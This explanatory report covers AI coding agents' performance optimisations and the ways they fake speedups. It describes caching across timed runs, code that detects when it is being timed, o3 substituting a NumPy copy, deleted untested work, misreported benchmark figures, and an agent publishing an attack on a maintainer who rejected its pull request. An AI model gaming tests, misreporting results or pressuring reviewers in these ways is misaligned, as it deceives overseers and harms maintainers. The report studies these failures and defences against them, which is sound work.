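PerfAgent sends its agent a new timing after every attempt. An agent trying to reduce a timing can sometimes do so without making the program faster in real use. Such a faked speedup is a form of reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing the work the score is supposed to measure.

### How a measured time can fall when nothing gets faster

The most common trick is to store a result and reuse it, which works because timing scripts repeat the workload. One SWE-fficiency script has pandas compute a hash (a short numerical fingerprint) for each of 100,000 values and reports the total time for five runs. If each run takes 10 milliseconds, an agent can add a few lines that save the first run's result and return it in the other four, cutting the total from 50 milliseconds to about 10. The measured speedup is about 5×, but computing the hashes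 once takes as long as before.

Caching is a standard optimisation, but the speedup is fake if ordinary programs don't repeat the same call on the same data. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark of code for graphics processors, some agents stored each output under the memory address of its input and returned it when that address came up again. This would not help real users, so the benchmark now copies the inputs between runs and prevents the same addresses from recurring.

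Other patches check whether they are being timed. Ma and colleagues saw code that inspected the call stack to find out which function had called it. If the caller was Python's timing tool or a function named "workload", the name used in SWE-fficiency's scripts, the code took a shortcut.

An agent can also remove work that the tests never check. In a GSO task from Pydantic, a data-validation library, the slow step was part of registering each newly generated class, which is needed to save objects of that class to a file. The developer made the step faster, but a Gemini model deleted the registration. Creating a class became almost instant, but saving an object failed with an error. The benchmark's tests passed because none of them saved an object.

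Some patches speed up only inputs like those in the timing script. One SWE-fficiency workload prints large arrays with xarray. An agent added a code path for very large arrays that formats only the first and last rows, and the project's own tests use arrays too small to trigger it.

In the most elaborate case, from GSO, OpenAI's o3 added a file that Python runs automatically when it starts. The file hid the copy of NumPy that o3 was supposed to optimise, loaded another copy already installed on the machine and inserted a fast function into it, so the benchmark timed the wrong copy.

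### HackDetector: a model that reads the patch

Correctness tests cannot tell a fake speedup from a real one if both produce the right output. To catch the fakes, two of GSO's creators announced HackDetector in November 2025 (Shetty and Jain, 2025). It gives GPT-5 the relevant tests, the expert's patch, the agent's patch and a short list of criteria for telling an improvement from a trick. GPT-5 judges the patch several times independently, and the majority decides. The majority's share of the votes is the confidence score, so seven votes out of nine would give about 78%.

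Run on every GSO task that recent leading models had attempted, the detector flagged an average of about 30% of a model's attempts as hacks. Correctness tests caught some of these, but hacks that passed the tests still made up 18% of all attempts. For some reasoning models, such as o3, that share reached 30%.

Few of the hacks were fast enough to count as solved tasks. The share of hacks fell as Shetty and Jain raised the speedup a patch had to reach, and was between 1% and 5% of attempts at GSO's usual threshold of 95% of the expert's speedup. One likely reason is that GSO's creators had already thrown out tasks where simple caching could match the expert. But even a few percent mattered in 2025, because the best models solved so few tasks. When the leaderboard counted hacks as failures, o3 fell from second place to sixth and Kimi-K2 from fifth to tenth.

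Shetty and Jain tuned the judge by checking hundreds of the hacks it had found. This would expose false alarms but not the fakes the judge had accepted as genuine, and they give no error rate for either. Taking a majority of several votes reduces random variation, but it doesn't correct a mistake GPT-5 makes every time.

Other tests suggest that such judges miss many hacks. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) report in *SpecBench* that GPT-5.2 detected only 63% of the hacks in TRACE, a collection of 517 agent sessions covering 54 kinds of hack.

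Some cases are hard to classify. GPT-5 sped up NumPy's exponential function for half-precision numbers, a format with only 65,536 possible values, by building a table of all the answers. The table is correct and would probably speed up programs that use this format. Shetty and Jain count the patch as a hack because it replaces NumPy's function with a wrapper that speeds up only the case some tests use, and drops other features of the original. A maintainer would have good reason to reject the patch, but it is more debatable whether the speedup is fake.

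### What is known about 2026 models

The GSO results that Shetty and colleagues released for 2026 models don't include verdicts on hacking, and the 2025 hack rates may not apply to these models.

The best evidence on faked speedups by newer models comes from Cui and Ma, whose benchmark, PERFOPT-Bench, consists of slow C programs. In the first round, a few speedups were implausibly large, reaching 492.8×. An audit of the 84 combinations of task, model and agent software found seven shortcuts, several of which produced the expected answers without doing the work. Cui and Ma discarded one result and repeated the other six under stricter rules, which brought the speedups down to between 1.0× and 13.1×. One new rule requires a dictionary lookup to return a value the program stored, not one computed from the key.

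Six of the seven cases involved GPT-5.5 and one involved Kimi-K2.6. The two models independently found the same shortcut on a task about solving sparse equations. Cui and Ma found nothing similar in the GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro sessions they examined. The audit concentrated on suspicious results and one expert reviewed them, so seven in 84 is not a hack rate. A fake with a believable 3× speedup could easily have gone unnoticed.

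Cui and Ma also explain why tuning to the test is hard to distinguish from legitimate optimisation. Engineers often profile a program on its usual workload and specialise it for that workload, which is sound practice if the program will run that workload in use. Cui and Ma's test is to replace the benchmark's contents with equivalent ones and see whether the optimisation still helps.

### Timing only the first run

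After seeing agents exploit early versions of SWE-fficiency, Ma and colleagues added two defences. One scans the lines a patch adds and fails the patch if they inspect the call stack, even if the agent has given the inspection function another name. Only one of the experts' patches does this, and it optimises a pandas function whose job is to inspect the stack.

The other defence starts a new process for every timing, so that a result stored during one timing is gone by the next. A stored result can still help within a single timing if that timing covers several runs. In the pandas hashing task, the benchmark takes 1,000 timings, each in its own process, and each process runs the workload five times. A result stored in the first run speeds up the other four.

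Deng and colleagues found many patches that exploited this gap. They detected these patches by combining GSO's judge with SWE-fficiency's stack check and reviewing every flagged patch by hand. When they ran the timings-only version of their agent loop on SWE-fficiency-Lite, the agent matched the expert on 62 tasks, but the detector flagged 18 of those 62 patches. Fourteen of the 18 stored results or other state between runs. In one pandas task, the workload repeatedly combined the same two indexes, and the agent's code combined them once and then returned the stored result.

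Next, the researchers gave the agent a script that timed only the first run, where a stored result cannot help, and repeated the experiment:

| What the script timed | Matched the expert | Flagged as hacks | Hack-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | 62% | 18 | 44% |
| First run only | 49% | 3 | 46% |

The number of genuine successes barely changed, so almost all of the 13-point drop in the raw score came from fakes disappearing. Timing a single run is noisier than averaging many, but the extra variation was under 3% of the running time on average.

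PerfAgent adopted first-run timing, but this did not solve the problem for every model. With GPT-5.1, only one of PerfAgent's 75 successful patches on SWE-fficiency-Lite was a suspected hack. With Kimi-K2, 14 of 46 were, compared with 4 of 26 when the same model ran in OpenHands. More rounds of feedback gave Kimi-K2 more real successes but also more suspected hacks.

Timing the first run can't catch tricks that work without repetition. One of the original 18 patches edited the project's test files. Another, in the plotting library Matplotlib, made a rotation function store the angle and postpone the calculation until the result was needed. The timing script never used the result, so the calculation never happened. A program that rotated a shape and then drew it would still have to do the calculation.

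### A regex engine tuned to its benchmark

An agent can also overfit a program to a benchmark without using any trick. If it keeps only the changes that lower the benchmark's times, the program gradually comes to suit those particular inputs and may get no faster on others. Programmers did this long before language models, but it took skilled engineers for Sun to find a way for its compiler to make one test in the SPECfp2000 suite 12× faster.

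In *The benchmarkpocalypse*, Luu describes how easy tuning to the test had become by August 2026. Luu had an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol build an engine for regular expressions, which are patterns that describe text to search for, such as any date or email address. The agent worked in a loop for a month with almost no supervision, measuring its progress on rebar, a fairly comprehensive set of regex benchmarks. Luu told the agent not to overfit. After about two weeks the engine, called FRE, roughly matched the widely used engine written in Rust, and after another two weeks it was 1.4× as fast by the agent's own measurements.

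Luu then tested FRE on benchmarks that the agent had not been using, from the text-search tool ripgrep. FRE was 10× slower than the Rust engine on the searches that finished in reasonable time, and Luu gave up waiting for some of the others. Luu then told the agent that it would also be judged on hidden benchmarks. After more work, FRE was 2.4× slower on them overall, and 4× slower on the ones Luu considered most important. Mentioning the hidden benchmarks seems to have worked better than asking the agent not to overfit, but this was one trial, and the extra working time may have helped too.

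Overfitting was only part of the problem. Before publishing, Luu spent a minute or two at a time checking the agent's figures on rebar and kept finding errors:

| Stage | FRE against the Rust engine, as the agent measured it | After Luu's corrections |
|---|---|---|
| After the month | 1.4× faster | 1.5× slower |
| A few more hours | 1.28× faster | 1.4× slower |
| One more night | 1.5× faster | Not checked |

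The first error was that the agent had changed how the benchmark called FRE, which allowed optimisations that the real rebar does not. Later, one test was meant to count the matches of a pattern that matches an entire text, and FRE returned the count without looking at the text. In another, FRE searched the whole input at once when it was supposed to search line by line. Luu calls these cheating. The corrections also mean that FRE was less overfitted than it first seemed, since it was 1.5× slower than the Rust engine on rebar and 2.4× slower on the hidden benchmarks. Luu wrote the post quickly and warns that other numbers in it may be wrong.

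### What held-out workloads catch and miss

The agent never sees Luu's ripgrep benchmarks or GSO's hidden tests while it is optimising, so these held-out workloads expose changes that rely on quirks of the visible inputs.

Zhao and colleagues used the same idea to test correctness in 30 tasks where agents build whole programs. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine features. In one task, Codex had to write a C compiler. It instead ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same session, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the software managing the session kept the table because it chose attempts by visible score.

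Hidden workloads do not catch a fake speedup that also works on them. If every hidden script also repeats its workload, a cache speeds up all of them, and o3's substitute NumPy would have worked on hidden tests as well as on visible ones. Hidden tests also miss damage to features they don't use, as with Pydantic's saved objects.

An agent can score poorly on hidden tests without cheating. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare, and that agents more often lost points because features they had built separately did not work together. They also cite EvilGenie, a benchmark on which language-model judges detected reward hacking better than held-out tests did. Using both makes sense, since a judge can read how a patch works and a hidden workload can measure whether it helps.

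Held-out workloads also become less useful each time someone acts on the results. A developer who checks every change against the same hidden benchmark and keeps the ones that do well is tuning to that benchmark too. The *ICST26 keynote* (2026), from a software-testing conference, describes how, with this kind of tuning, a tool's score on one benchmark can keep rising while its score on a separate benchmark of the same kind stays level or falls. It recommends a reusable holdout, a machine learning technique that limits this effect.

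The choice of held-out workload also matters. In a follow-up experiment in *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore*, Luu had an agent add FRE to ripgrep so that a long search could switch to a faster, specially compiled matcher partway through. Ripgrep became 2× to 4× faster on a few very simple queries from Luu's search history, but only about 7% faster on held-out queries that better represented that history and were long enough for the new matcher to be worth using.

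## When a faster program no longer does the same thing

Even when an agent's speedup is real, the program may no longer give the same results, and often neither the agent nor the reviewer notices.

Optimisation is prone to this problem because it replaces code that already works. Unlike a new feature, an optimisation gives people nothing new to try out, so they mostly look at the timings. Having many tests helps less than one might expect, because developers wrote them with the old code in mind. For example, a function that scans a list from start to end works whatever the order, so nobody has a reason to test it on an unsorted list. If an agent replaces the scan with a search that needs sorted data, the function can return wrong results on unsorted lists and still pass every test.

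### A cache that returns an old price

Suppose an online shop has a function that looks up a product's price. Each call sends a query to the database and takes 5 milliseconds, so a page listing 100 products spends half a second on prices. An agent adds a cache:

```
prices = {}

def get_price(product_id):
    if product_id not in prices:
        prices[product_id] = query_database(product_id)
    return prices[product_id]
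```

The first lookup of a product still goes to the database, but the function then keeps the answer in `prices` and returns it on every later call. A timing script that reads the same prices repeatedly will show a very large speedup. Customers will notice it too, since shops read prices far more often than they change them.

At 9:00 a customer looks at a mug that costs £12, and the function stores that price. At 10:00 the manager raises the price to £15 in the database. At 10:05 another customer opens the page and still sees £12, as will everyone else until the program restarts. If the shop runs on several servers, each has its own cache, so two customers may see different prices at the same moment.

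The shop's tests might include these:

- Add a mug at £12, call `get_price` and expect 12.
- Ask for a product that does not exist and expect an error.
- Change a mug's price to £15 and check that the database now contains 15.

All three tests still pass. None of them looks up a price, changes it and looks it up again, because with the old code a second lookup would have tested nothing new. The tests run every line of the new function, so a coverage report would show 100%. They might have exposed the fault if two of them had happened to use the same product number with different prices.

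A test that the agent adds may not help either. For GitButler, a program for managing code changes, Copilot wrote a cache that keeps the user's name and email for 30 seconds, which the maintainer turned down because the project already had a cache. According to Qi and colleagues, Copilot's test fetched the name twice and checked that only one request reached the underlying settings. In the shop, a test like that would pass because of the same behaviour that shows customers the old price.

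The agent could make the program delete a stored price whenever the program changes that price. This would miss changes made elsewhere, such as a script loading a supplier's new prices straight into the database. The program could also discard each stored price after 30 seconds, so a wrong price could still appear but would not last longer than that. The shop might accept a 30-second delay on its product pages but not at checkout. Somebody has to make that decision, and it comes up often. Caching was the main remedy in 20% of the agent fixes that Qi and colleagues classified, more than any other technique.

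### Other ways the results can change

The Java library java-util includes a compact map that stores values under keys. An agent replaced the map's scan through the keys with a binary search, which halves the remaining range at each step, and lookups among 600 keys became 4.8× faster. But binary search needs sorted keys, and when a program inserted keys in descending order, the new code failed to find an existing key. The project later fixed this.

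Rounding errors are harder to spot. An agent switched the covariance function in numbagg, a Python library for statistics on arrays, to a formula that reads the data only once. When Qi and colleagues shifted the data up by a million, the result was wrong by as much as 13%. Formulas of this kind can lose accuracy because they subtract one large number from another that is nearly equal. For example, the variance of 1,000,001, 1,000,002 and 1,000,003 is 1. A common one-pass method calculates it by adding up the squares of the numbers, which gives 3,000,012,000,014, then subtracting the square of their total divided by three, which is 3,000,012,000,012, and halving the difference. The two large numbers agree in their first 12 digits, and a computer normally keeps about 16, so few digits remain for the answer. With longer lists of less tidy numbers, rounding errors can be a large part of what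 is left. A test with small numbers would probably not reveal the error.

Some optimisations stop code from handling unusual cases correctly. After one such change, EliCS, a TypeScript library for organising the objects in a game or simulation, failed when a program registered its 32nd type of component, which suggests that the new code gives each type one bit of a 32-bit integer. Ma and colleagues describe a worse failure in SWE-fficiency. An agent changed a pandas function that should apply a calculation to each group of rows, and the new version returned its input unchanged.

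Code for graphics processors (GPUs) can easily lose the special value NaN, "not a number", which marks an invalid result such as zero divided by zero. Engineers training an AI model rely on NaNs to notice that something has gone wrong. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) examined 2,638 AI-written kernels (small GPU programs) that a public system had already accepted. Of these, 39.5% failed checks in ways that rounding differences can't explain, such as having NaNs in different places from the original. In 868 kernels, the output was an ordinary number where the original gave NaN or infinity.

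Without that one check, the figure falls from 39.5% to 8.7%. The kernels' creators may never have intended them to handle invalid inputs. Shah and Shrestha answer that each kernel was supposed to be a drop-in replacement for a specific module in PyTorch, a widely used AI library, and that the module does pass NaN on. That is a reasonable standard for a replacement, although a user whose data never contains NaN would not be affected.

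Running work in parallel can create a race condition, where the result depends on the timing of the threads. Suppose a theatre's website reads the number of seats left, subtracts one and writes the new number back. If an agent lets the site process orders in parallel, two threads can both read "1" and both sell the last seat. A test with a single order will always pass, and even a test with two simultaneous orders may pass a thousand times before the threads happen to overlap. In 10% of the agents' fixes, the main change was to how threads or tasks run together.

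A change in timing can also break a program without causing a race condition. VibeTunnel shows a computer's terminal in a web browser. An agent made it wait for a pause in the output before sending an update, which cut the number of updates by 75% when output came in bursts. But when output arrived steadily, there was no pause, and the animation on screen froze for four seconds.

Finally, postponing work also postpones its errors. In a project called Thoth, Copilot made the program load some large packages when it receives its first command instead of at startup, and reported that loading time fell from about 170 milliseconds to 13. If one of those packages were missing, the old program would fail at once, while the person installing it was still watching. The new one would start normally and fail on the first command. The maintainer rejected the change for a different reason, which was that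 every session sends that command and would still have to wait.

### How often agents' fixes change behaviour

Ma and colleagues ran the existing tests for the affected code on every patch in SWE-fficiency. The share of patches that failed at least one varied widely between models:

| Model | Patches that failed tests |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 15% |
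| GPT-5 | 18% |
| Qwen3 Coder Plus | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 19% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25% |
| Kimi K2 | 26% |
| GLM-4.6 | 33% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% |
| GPT-5 mini | 45% |

Newer and larger models generally did better, but even the best broke something in about one in eleven tasks. The agents had instructions for running the project's tests, so they could have caught these failures before submitting.

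Code can pass its tests even if an optimisation has changed what it does. *SemOpt* (2025) describes a system that finds places where known optimisations apply and uses a language model to rewrite the code there. About 73.7% of its suggestions compiled and 72.4% passed the tests, so hardly any that compiled went on to fail. Either nearly all the suggestions were correct or the tests seldom checked the changed behaviour. *SemOpt* doesn't rule out the second explanation and recommends that a person review every suggestion.

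Qi and colleagues looked for changes in behavior that tests miss. For 30 agent fixes that maintainers had merged, the researchers generated tests for every changed line and repaired the tests until they compiled. They then ran the tests on the old and new code and recorded every input on which the outputs differed. The generated tests reached all the performance-related changes in 28 of the 30 fixes, compared with only 10 for the tests that came with the fixes.

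The outputs differed in 24 fixes. In ten of these, the difference was intended or had no consequences, as with a parser that now reports an error on input that used to make it hang. The other 14 changed behaviour in ways their descriptions did not mention. In ten of the 14, the new code failed or gave a different result on inputs the function was supposed to handle and that had worked before.

The faults in java-util, numbagg and EliCS are three of those ten. Another is in a permissions library where one role can inherit rights from another, so that an editor, for example, can do everything a viewer can. If a condition on the editor's own permission failed, the new code ignored the right inherited from the viewer and refused access. Another project's rate limiter, which blocks clients that send too many requests, let a blocked client back in once more than 1,024 clients were active, presumably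 because it had discarded that client's record to save memory. The compiler for a language called Mochi produced a string where the correct result was a number. None of the inputs that exposed these faults appeared in the fixes' own tests.

The sample is too small and selective to give an error rate for agent fixes in general. Qi and colleagues chose projects that were easy to build and changes that ran without a network or database. That leaves out most caches like the shop's, so the study provides little evidence about stale data. The fixes date from October 2025 or earlier. The researchers did not run the same tests on fixes written by people, so it is unclear whether people make fewer of these mistakes.

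### Running more tests

Before merging a fix, a maintainer can run every test that the change might affect, much as Deng and colleagues' PerfAgent does after each attempt. This guards against an agent that tests too narrowly, but it won't catch a change in behavior that no existing test checks.

Line coverage is also a poor guide to which tests are missing. In the 30 merged fixes, the accompanying tests executed a median of 89% of the relevant changed lines but still missed the harmful inputs. Mutation testing is a better guide. A tool plants small faults in the code, such as "less than" in place of "less than or equal to", and runs the tests after each one. If they all still pass, they execute that code without checking what it does, and someone has to write the missing test.

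### Running the old and new versions side by side

In differential testing, the old program's output counts as correct. A tool runs both versions on the same inputs and compares the results, so nobody has to work out the expected output in advance. Qi and colleagues used this method to find the 14 undisclosed changes.

*DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) automatically generates tests to find behavior that a pull request changes in a Python project. The changed code is often in an internal function that outside programs never call directly, so the tool traces the chain of callers back to a public function. It gives this chain to a language model, which writes tests and repairs those that do not run. The tool then shows the model which changed lines the tests have not reached and prompts it for more tests. It counts lines in both the old and new versions because deleted lines exist only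 in the old one. The tests exposed a difference in 78.2% of 463 pull requests.

Most of those pull requests added features or fixed bugs, so many of the differences were intended. *Testora* (2025) separates intended differences from unintended ones by comparing them with the pull request's description. It found 19 real problems, using about 12 minutes of computing and $0.003 per pull request. Optimisations should be easier to sort, because nearly any difference in results is suspicious.

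One limit of DiffTestGen is that it stops once its tests reach every changed line of an optimisation. With the shop's cache, a single call to `get_price` runs all the new code and gives the same answer in both versions, so DiffTestGen might never try a lookup, a price change and then another lookup.

It also reruns every test and discards any whose result varies. This makes sense for ordinary code, where such tests produce false alarms, but a race condition also makes results vary. For a change to parallel code, it would be better to keep any test that gives consistent results on the old version but not on the new one, and to treat it as a warning.

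The other difficulty is deciding how closely the two programs' numerical results must match. An exact comparison flags harmless differences in the last digit, and a loose one misses real errors. The usual test for AI-written GPU kernels tries a few random inputs of one size and accepts results within about 1% of the original's. Shah and Shrestha calculated how much rounding error a correct program should accumulate, which grows with the square root of the number of values it adds. They also tested different input sizes, extreme values and repeated runs. Their checks rejected 1,487 kernels that the usual test accepted, while the usual test rejected only 14 that theirs accepted.

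### Replaying real traffic

Generated test inputs are guesses about what users do. A company that runs its own service can record real requests, send copies to the old and new versions, and compare the replies. Real requests include combinations that testers would not think of, roughly as often as they occur in use.

Replaying recorded requests works best when they only read data. A replayed order must not charge the customer again, so the company needs a separate copy of the database for each version, starting from the same state. The recording also has to include the relevant events in the right order. A recording of an hour in which the shop changed no prices would show no difference between the two versions of `get_price`, but a full day that included price changes probably would. Rare events, such as the last day of the tax year, may not occur in any recording. Some faults will therefore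 appear only after release, and companies limit the harm by releasing changes in stages.

### Proving that two programs are equivalent

Testing covers some inputs, while a proof can cover all of them. If a reviewer asks a language model to explain why the new version is equivalent to the old, the explanation may be convincing but have a hole in it. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026) gives an example using a program that draws the Mandelbrot set, a fractal. The optimised version stores two squares for reuse and resets its variables to zero at the start of each pixel, whereas the original resets them at the end of the previous one. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly judged the programs equivalent, but its argument included the false claim that two variables always have the same values in both programs at the top of the main loop. In one run, they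 were 0 and 0 at that point in the original and 5 and 0 in the optimised version.

The researchers then had five models write arguments about 200 pairs of small programs in two invented languages, in a format that software can check step by step. Without feedback, between 36% and 94% of a model's proofs passed. Reporting the failed steps to the models raised the overall share from 56.4% to 80%, and the two strongest models reached 97%. Every pair was equivalent, so the experiment did not measure how often a model would notice a broken optimisation. The models also approved 27 of the 411 claims that an automatic solver proved false, which is a reason not to let a model be the only judge of its own argument.

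Automatic checkers such as Alive2 have existed for years, mainly for the changes that compilers make. Alive2 examines only a limited number of repetitions of each loop, and it can run out of time on long stretches of code. In one project where a model rewrote code to process several values at once, Alive2 could confirm only 38.2% of the test programs. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) instead has a language model write a proof or look for an input that shows the change is wrong. Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, then checks the result, so a false proof from the model is rejected.

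A checker can also find faults that tests miss. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (2025) compared an AI-written kernel, produced by 13 rounds of optimisation, with a simple reference version. The checks on AI-written kernels also found reads past the end of an array, which had not crashed the tests because they returned zeros.

*Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) combines optimisation with proof. Its agent, Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, has to submit a faster function in Lean together with a proof that it gives the same result as the old one on every input. Proving software correct normally requires a precise description of what it should do, which is hard to write. Here the old function serves as the description.

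One function finds the longest increasing series of numbers in a list, keeping their order but allowing gaps. For each number, the old code tried both taking it and skipping it, so each extra number could double the work. The agent replaced this with a table that records the longest increasing series starting at each position, and the function ran more than 4,000 times as fast. The proof had to show that the table entries match the old calculation for every remaining part of the list and every number that might come before it.

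For 156 of 189 short functions, the agent found a faster version that was proved correct. Most gains were small, with a median speedup of about 1.12×, but 38 functions became more than twice as fast. Some of the most valuable rewrites may be the hardest to prove, and when a proof fails, the agent can't tell from the failure alone whether the new code is wrong or the proof is incomplete.

To try the method on whole applications, Ye and colleagues had agents translate existing C, C++, Go and Rust programs into Lean. The agent then optimised 17 of these translations with 92 proved rewrites. Individual functions typically became 1.4× faster, but whole applications became only about 1.12× faster because the rewritten functions accounted for part of the running time. The optimised applications still ran at roughly a seventh of the speed of the original programs.

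The proofs also compare the optimised version with the Lean translation, not with the original program. Across 40 translated programs, the Lean versions passed 87.7% of the tests that the originals passed. If a translation omits a rarely used option, the optimised version will omit it too, and the proof will still be valid. Ye and colleagues suggest working directly on Rust, using an existing tool that converts some Rust code into a form that can be used in Lean proofs.

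Their method does not yet cover functions that read files, use a network or run in parallel, because Lean has no definition of what those operations do. This excludes `get_price`. Ye and colleagues propose treating replies from outside the function as inputs to it, which would let Lean compare the two versions. The faulty cache would then fail the comparison, because after the price change the old code returns 15 and the new code returns 12.

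A correct cache could also fail a check for strict equivalence because it sends fewer queries than the old code, and a harmless change in rounding could fail for the same reason, that its behaviour is not identical. Someone would have to define which differences are acceptable, and if the definition left out something users rely on, an optimisation that broke it would still have a valid proof.

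## Agents' performance fixes in open-source projects

Anyone can propose a change to a public software project, but a maintainer decides whether to merge it. By late 2025, maintainers had merged about half of the performance fixes that coding agents had proposed. They often did so within hours, and there was seldom any sign that someone had measured the speedup. Researchers later re-ran some of these fixes. Most of the merged ones they tested made the program faster, but some made no difference to its speed or slowed it down.

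### How Qi and colleagues collected the fixes

Qi and colleagues started with AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by coding agents. They took the 71,677 pull requests from projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's measure of popularity). Copilot, Codex, Devin, Cursor, Claude Code and Google's Jules had opened these by 24 October 2025.

A text filter kept 7,660 pull requests whose wording suggested a performance fix, such as "takes too long". Two language models then classified each one, and a third settled disagreements. This left 1,613 that seemed to remove an inefficiency from the product itself rather than, for example, speed up the project's tests. Two of the researchers independently checked all of them, and a third resolved disagreements. They removed 351, mostly new features or code cleanup that mentioned performance in passing. The remaining 1,262 fixes come from 582 projects.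 The text filter probably missed about a tenth of all performance fixes.

Agents tended to use one main remedy for each kind of slowness. They fixed repeated computation, the most common kind, by caching in 67% of cases. They fixed badly managed locks by changing how threads or tasks run together (84%) and inefficient library calls by switching to a different call (63%). Redundant data processing had no standard remedy, and the most common one, grouping the work into batches, was used in only 23% of cases.

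In 46% of the agents' fixes, several files had to change together for one optimisation to work. A 2023 study by Zhao and colleagues found the same in 27% of 570 human fixes, but those came from 13 projects chosen differently. The agents' edits to each file were usually small. One common fix was a new cache or helper shared by several parts of the program, which typically adds a lot of code and deletes very little.

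### How maintainers decide

By the end of the study period, 1,105 of the 1,262 pull requests were closed. Maintainers had merged 625 of those closed (57%). Qi and colleagues call the other 480 rejected, although some timed out.

| Agent | Closed fixes | Merged | Whose account opens the pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 408 | 73% | The person running the agent |
| Claude Code | 51 | 73% | The person running the agent |
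| Jules | 15 | 73% | The agent's own |
| Copilot | 397 | 50% | The agent's own |
| Cursor | 89 | 42% | The person running the agent |
| Devin | 145 | 30% | The agent's own |

The last column matters because people who run Codex, Claude Code or Cursor usually merge their own agent's work. They merged 306 fixes this way, 209 of them within an hour, and 97% of those 209 have no written comment from a person. For example, the owner of wavesurfer.js, a library that displays audio, merged a 19-line Codex fix four minutes after opening it. The fix was meant to store a recording's frequencies so that zooming in would not recalculate them. But it checks a stored value that nothing sets, so the program still recalculates the frequencies whenever it draws from decoded audio.

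Rejected pull requests took a median of about 24 hours to close, against 1.2 hours for merged ones. In 61% of rejections, nobody gave a reason. More than a third were closed within a day without any human comment. The most common stated reason was inactivity (9%), nearly always on pull requests from Devin, which closes its own after a week without activity. Reviewers called the change incorrect or harmful in 8% of rejections and doubted the performance benefit in 6%.

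Reviewers asked for a measurement in only 13 of the 480 pull requests. In one, Copilot proposed caching certain lookups in a graphics modification for the game Skyrim. A reviewer asked how much this would save in practice, and Copilot replied that the gains were "much smaller than initially described". The pull request was closed four hours after it was opened.

A maintainer can also reject a fix for reasons unrelated to speed. In February 2026 an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun tried to speed up Matplotlib by replacing calls to a slow NumPy function. According to the agent's blog post *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), its first version changed all 52 calls, across 20 files, and failed to build. The final version changed three files. In a second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent reported that the time had fallen from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds.

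The maintainer Scott Shambaugh closed the pull request, and the agent published a post attacking Shambaugh. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that Matplotlib requires a person to be involved in new code contributions and had reserved this task for beginners. Shambaugh had found the speedup, benchmarked it and written up the task, which took longer than making the change would have. The maintainers later decided against accepting the change from anyone because the gain was "too fragile / machine-specific".

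### Merging follows the project's history with agents

Few reviewers explain their decisions, so Qi and colleagues compared merged and rejected fixes. Fixes that came with evidence were not merged more often. About 15% of merged fixes included a measurement, compared with 20% of rejected ones. Maintainers merged 51% of the fixes that included a performance test or benchmark and 58% of those that changed no tests. These small differences could be due to chance or to the mix of agents.

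A better predictor was how the project had treated earlier pull requests from agents. Where it had merged at most 40% of them, a new performance fix had a 33% chance. Where it had merged over 90%, the chance was 84%. The record of the particular agent mattered too:

| Pull requests from the same agent that the project had already merged | New performance fixes merged |
|---|---|
| None, and the agent was new to the project | 37% |
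| None, although the agent had tried before | 31% |
| 1 to 4 | 51% |
| 5 to 19 | 58% |
| 20 or more | 70% |

The pattern held after the researchers adjusted for the agent, the size of the change, the project's popularity and other features of the fix. Similarly, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, found that the submitter's characteristics had the most influence on whether a pull request was merged. They studied 40,214 pull requests of all kinds, by people and agents.

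A high merge rate doesn't prove that a good record causes maintainers to trust an agent. A project may merge nearly everything because its owner runs the agent and likes the results, or because its users give the agent easier tasks.

Merged fixes also replaced more of the existing code than rejected ones, which more often added new code alongside it. Deletions made up 26% of the changed lines in merged fixes and 15% in rejected ones, with a similar pattern for each of the three largest agents. Codex's change to Proto.Actor, which made many calls share one random-number generator, added 32 lines and deleted 30. The person running Codex merged it eight minutes after opening it. In an online shop called nuxtcommerce, Codex added 48 lines of caching and deleted 9, and the owner closed the change without comment.

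Code quality probably matters more than these statistics suggest. Qi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 40 pairs of fixes, each with one merged and one rejected fix by the same agent in the same project, and removed everything that revealed the outcome. Claude Opus chose the merged fix in 33 pairs, often because it was easier to read or added less complexity. Picking the fix with more deletions would have identified the merged one in only 24 pairs. However, the model may have seen some of these public pull requests in training, and some merged fixes may have improved during review.

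### Re-running the rejected fixes

Qi and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether the fixes worked. The first used a random sample of 30 rejected fixes that included a measurement, balanced across programming languages. Seven would not run because they needed a live database or a very large build.

A Claude Opus agent tested the other 23. It received the code before and after the change, the pull request's text and the claimed numbers, but not the maintainers' decision. It used the workload named in the pull request if there was one, or a test that came with the fix. For 16 of the 23, it had to write its own workload. It ran each version three times and compared the median times, or another measure such as memory use.

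A claim held if the fix achieved at least half of the claimed gain. A claimed 3× speedup is a gain of 2 over the original 1×, so the measured speedup had to reach 2×. If the pull request included no number, a measured speedup of 1.2× was enough.

Six of the 23 claims held, four held in part and 13 failed. Of the 13 failures, six made the program slower, five made no measurable difference, one crashed and one did not contain the change it described. A fix for the build tool Rsbuild was described as 2–7× faster but was slower at every input size. In a plug-in for the 3D program Blender, a new cache made one benchmark 57× slower. The "before" and "after" profiles in that pull request came from the same version of the code, so they could not have shown the cache's effect.

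Some rejected fixes did work. One reduced a chart's redraws by a factor of 37, and another cut memory allocations from 218 per operation to 27.

The 26% failure rate has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points because the sample has only 23 fixes. The agent may also have chosen some workloads that the fixes weren't meant to improve. The sample includes only fixes that reported a measurement, and most rejected fixes did not.
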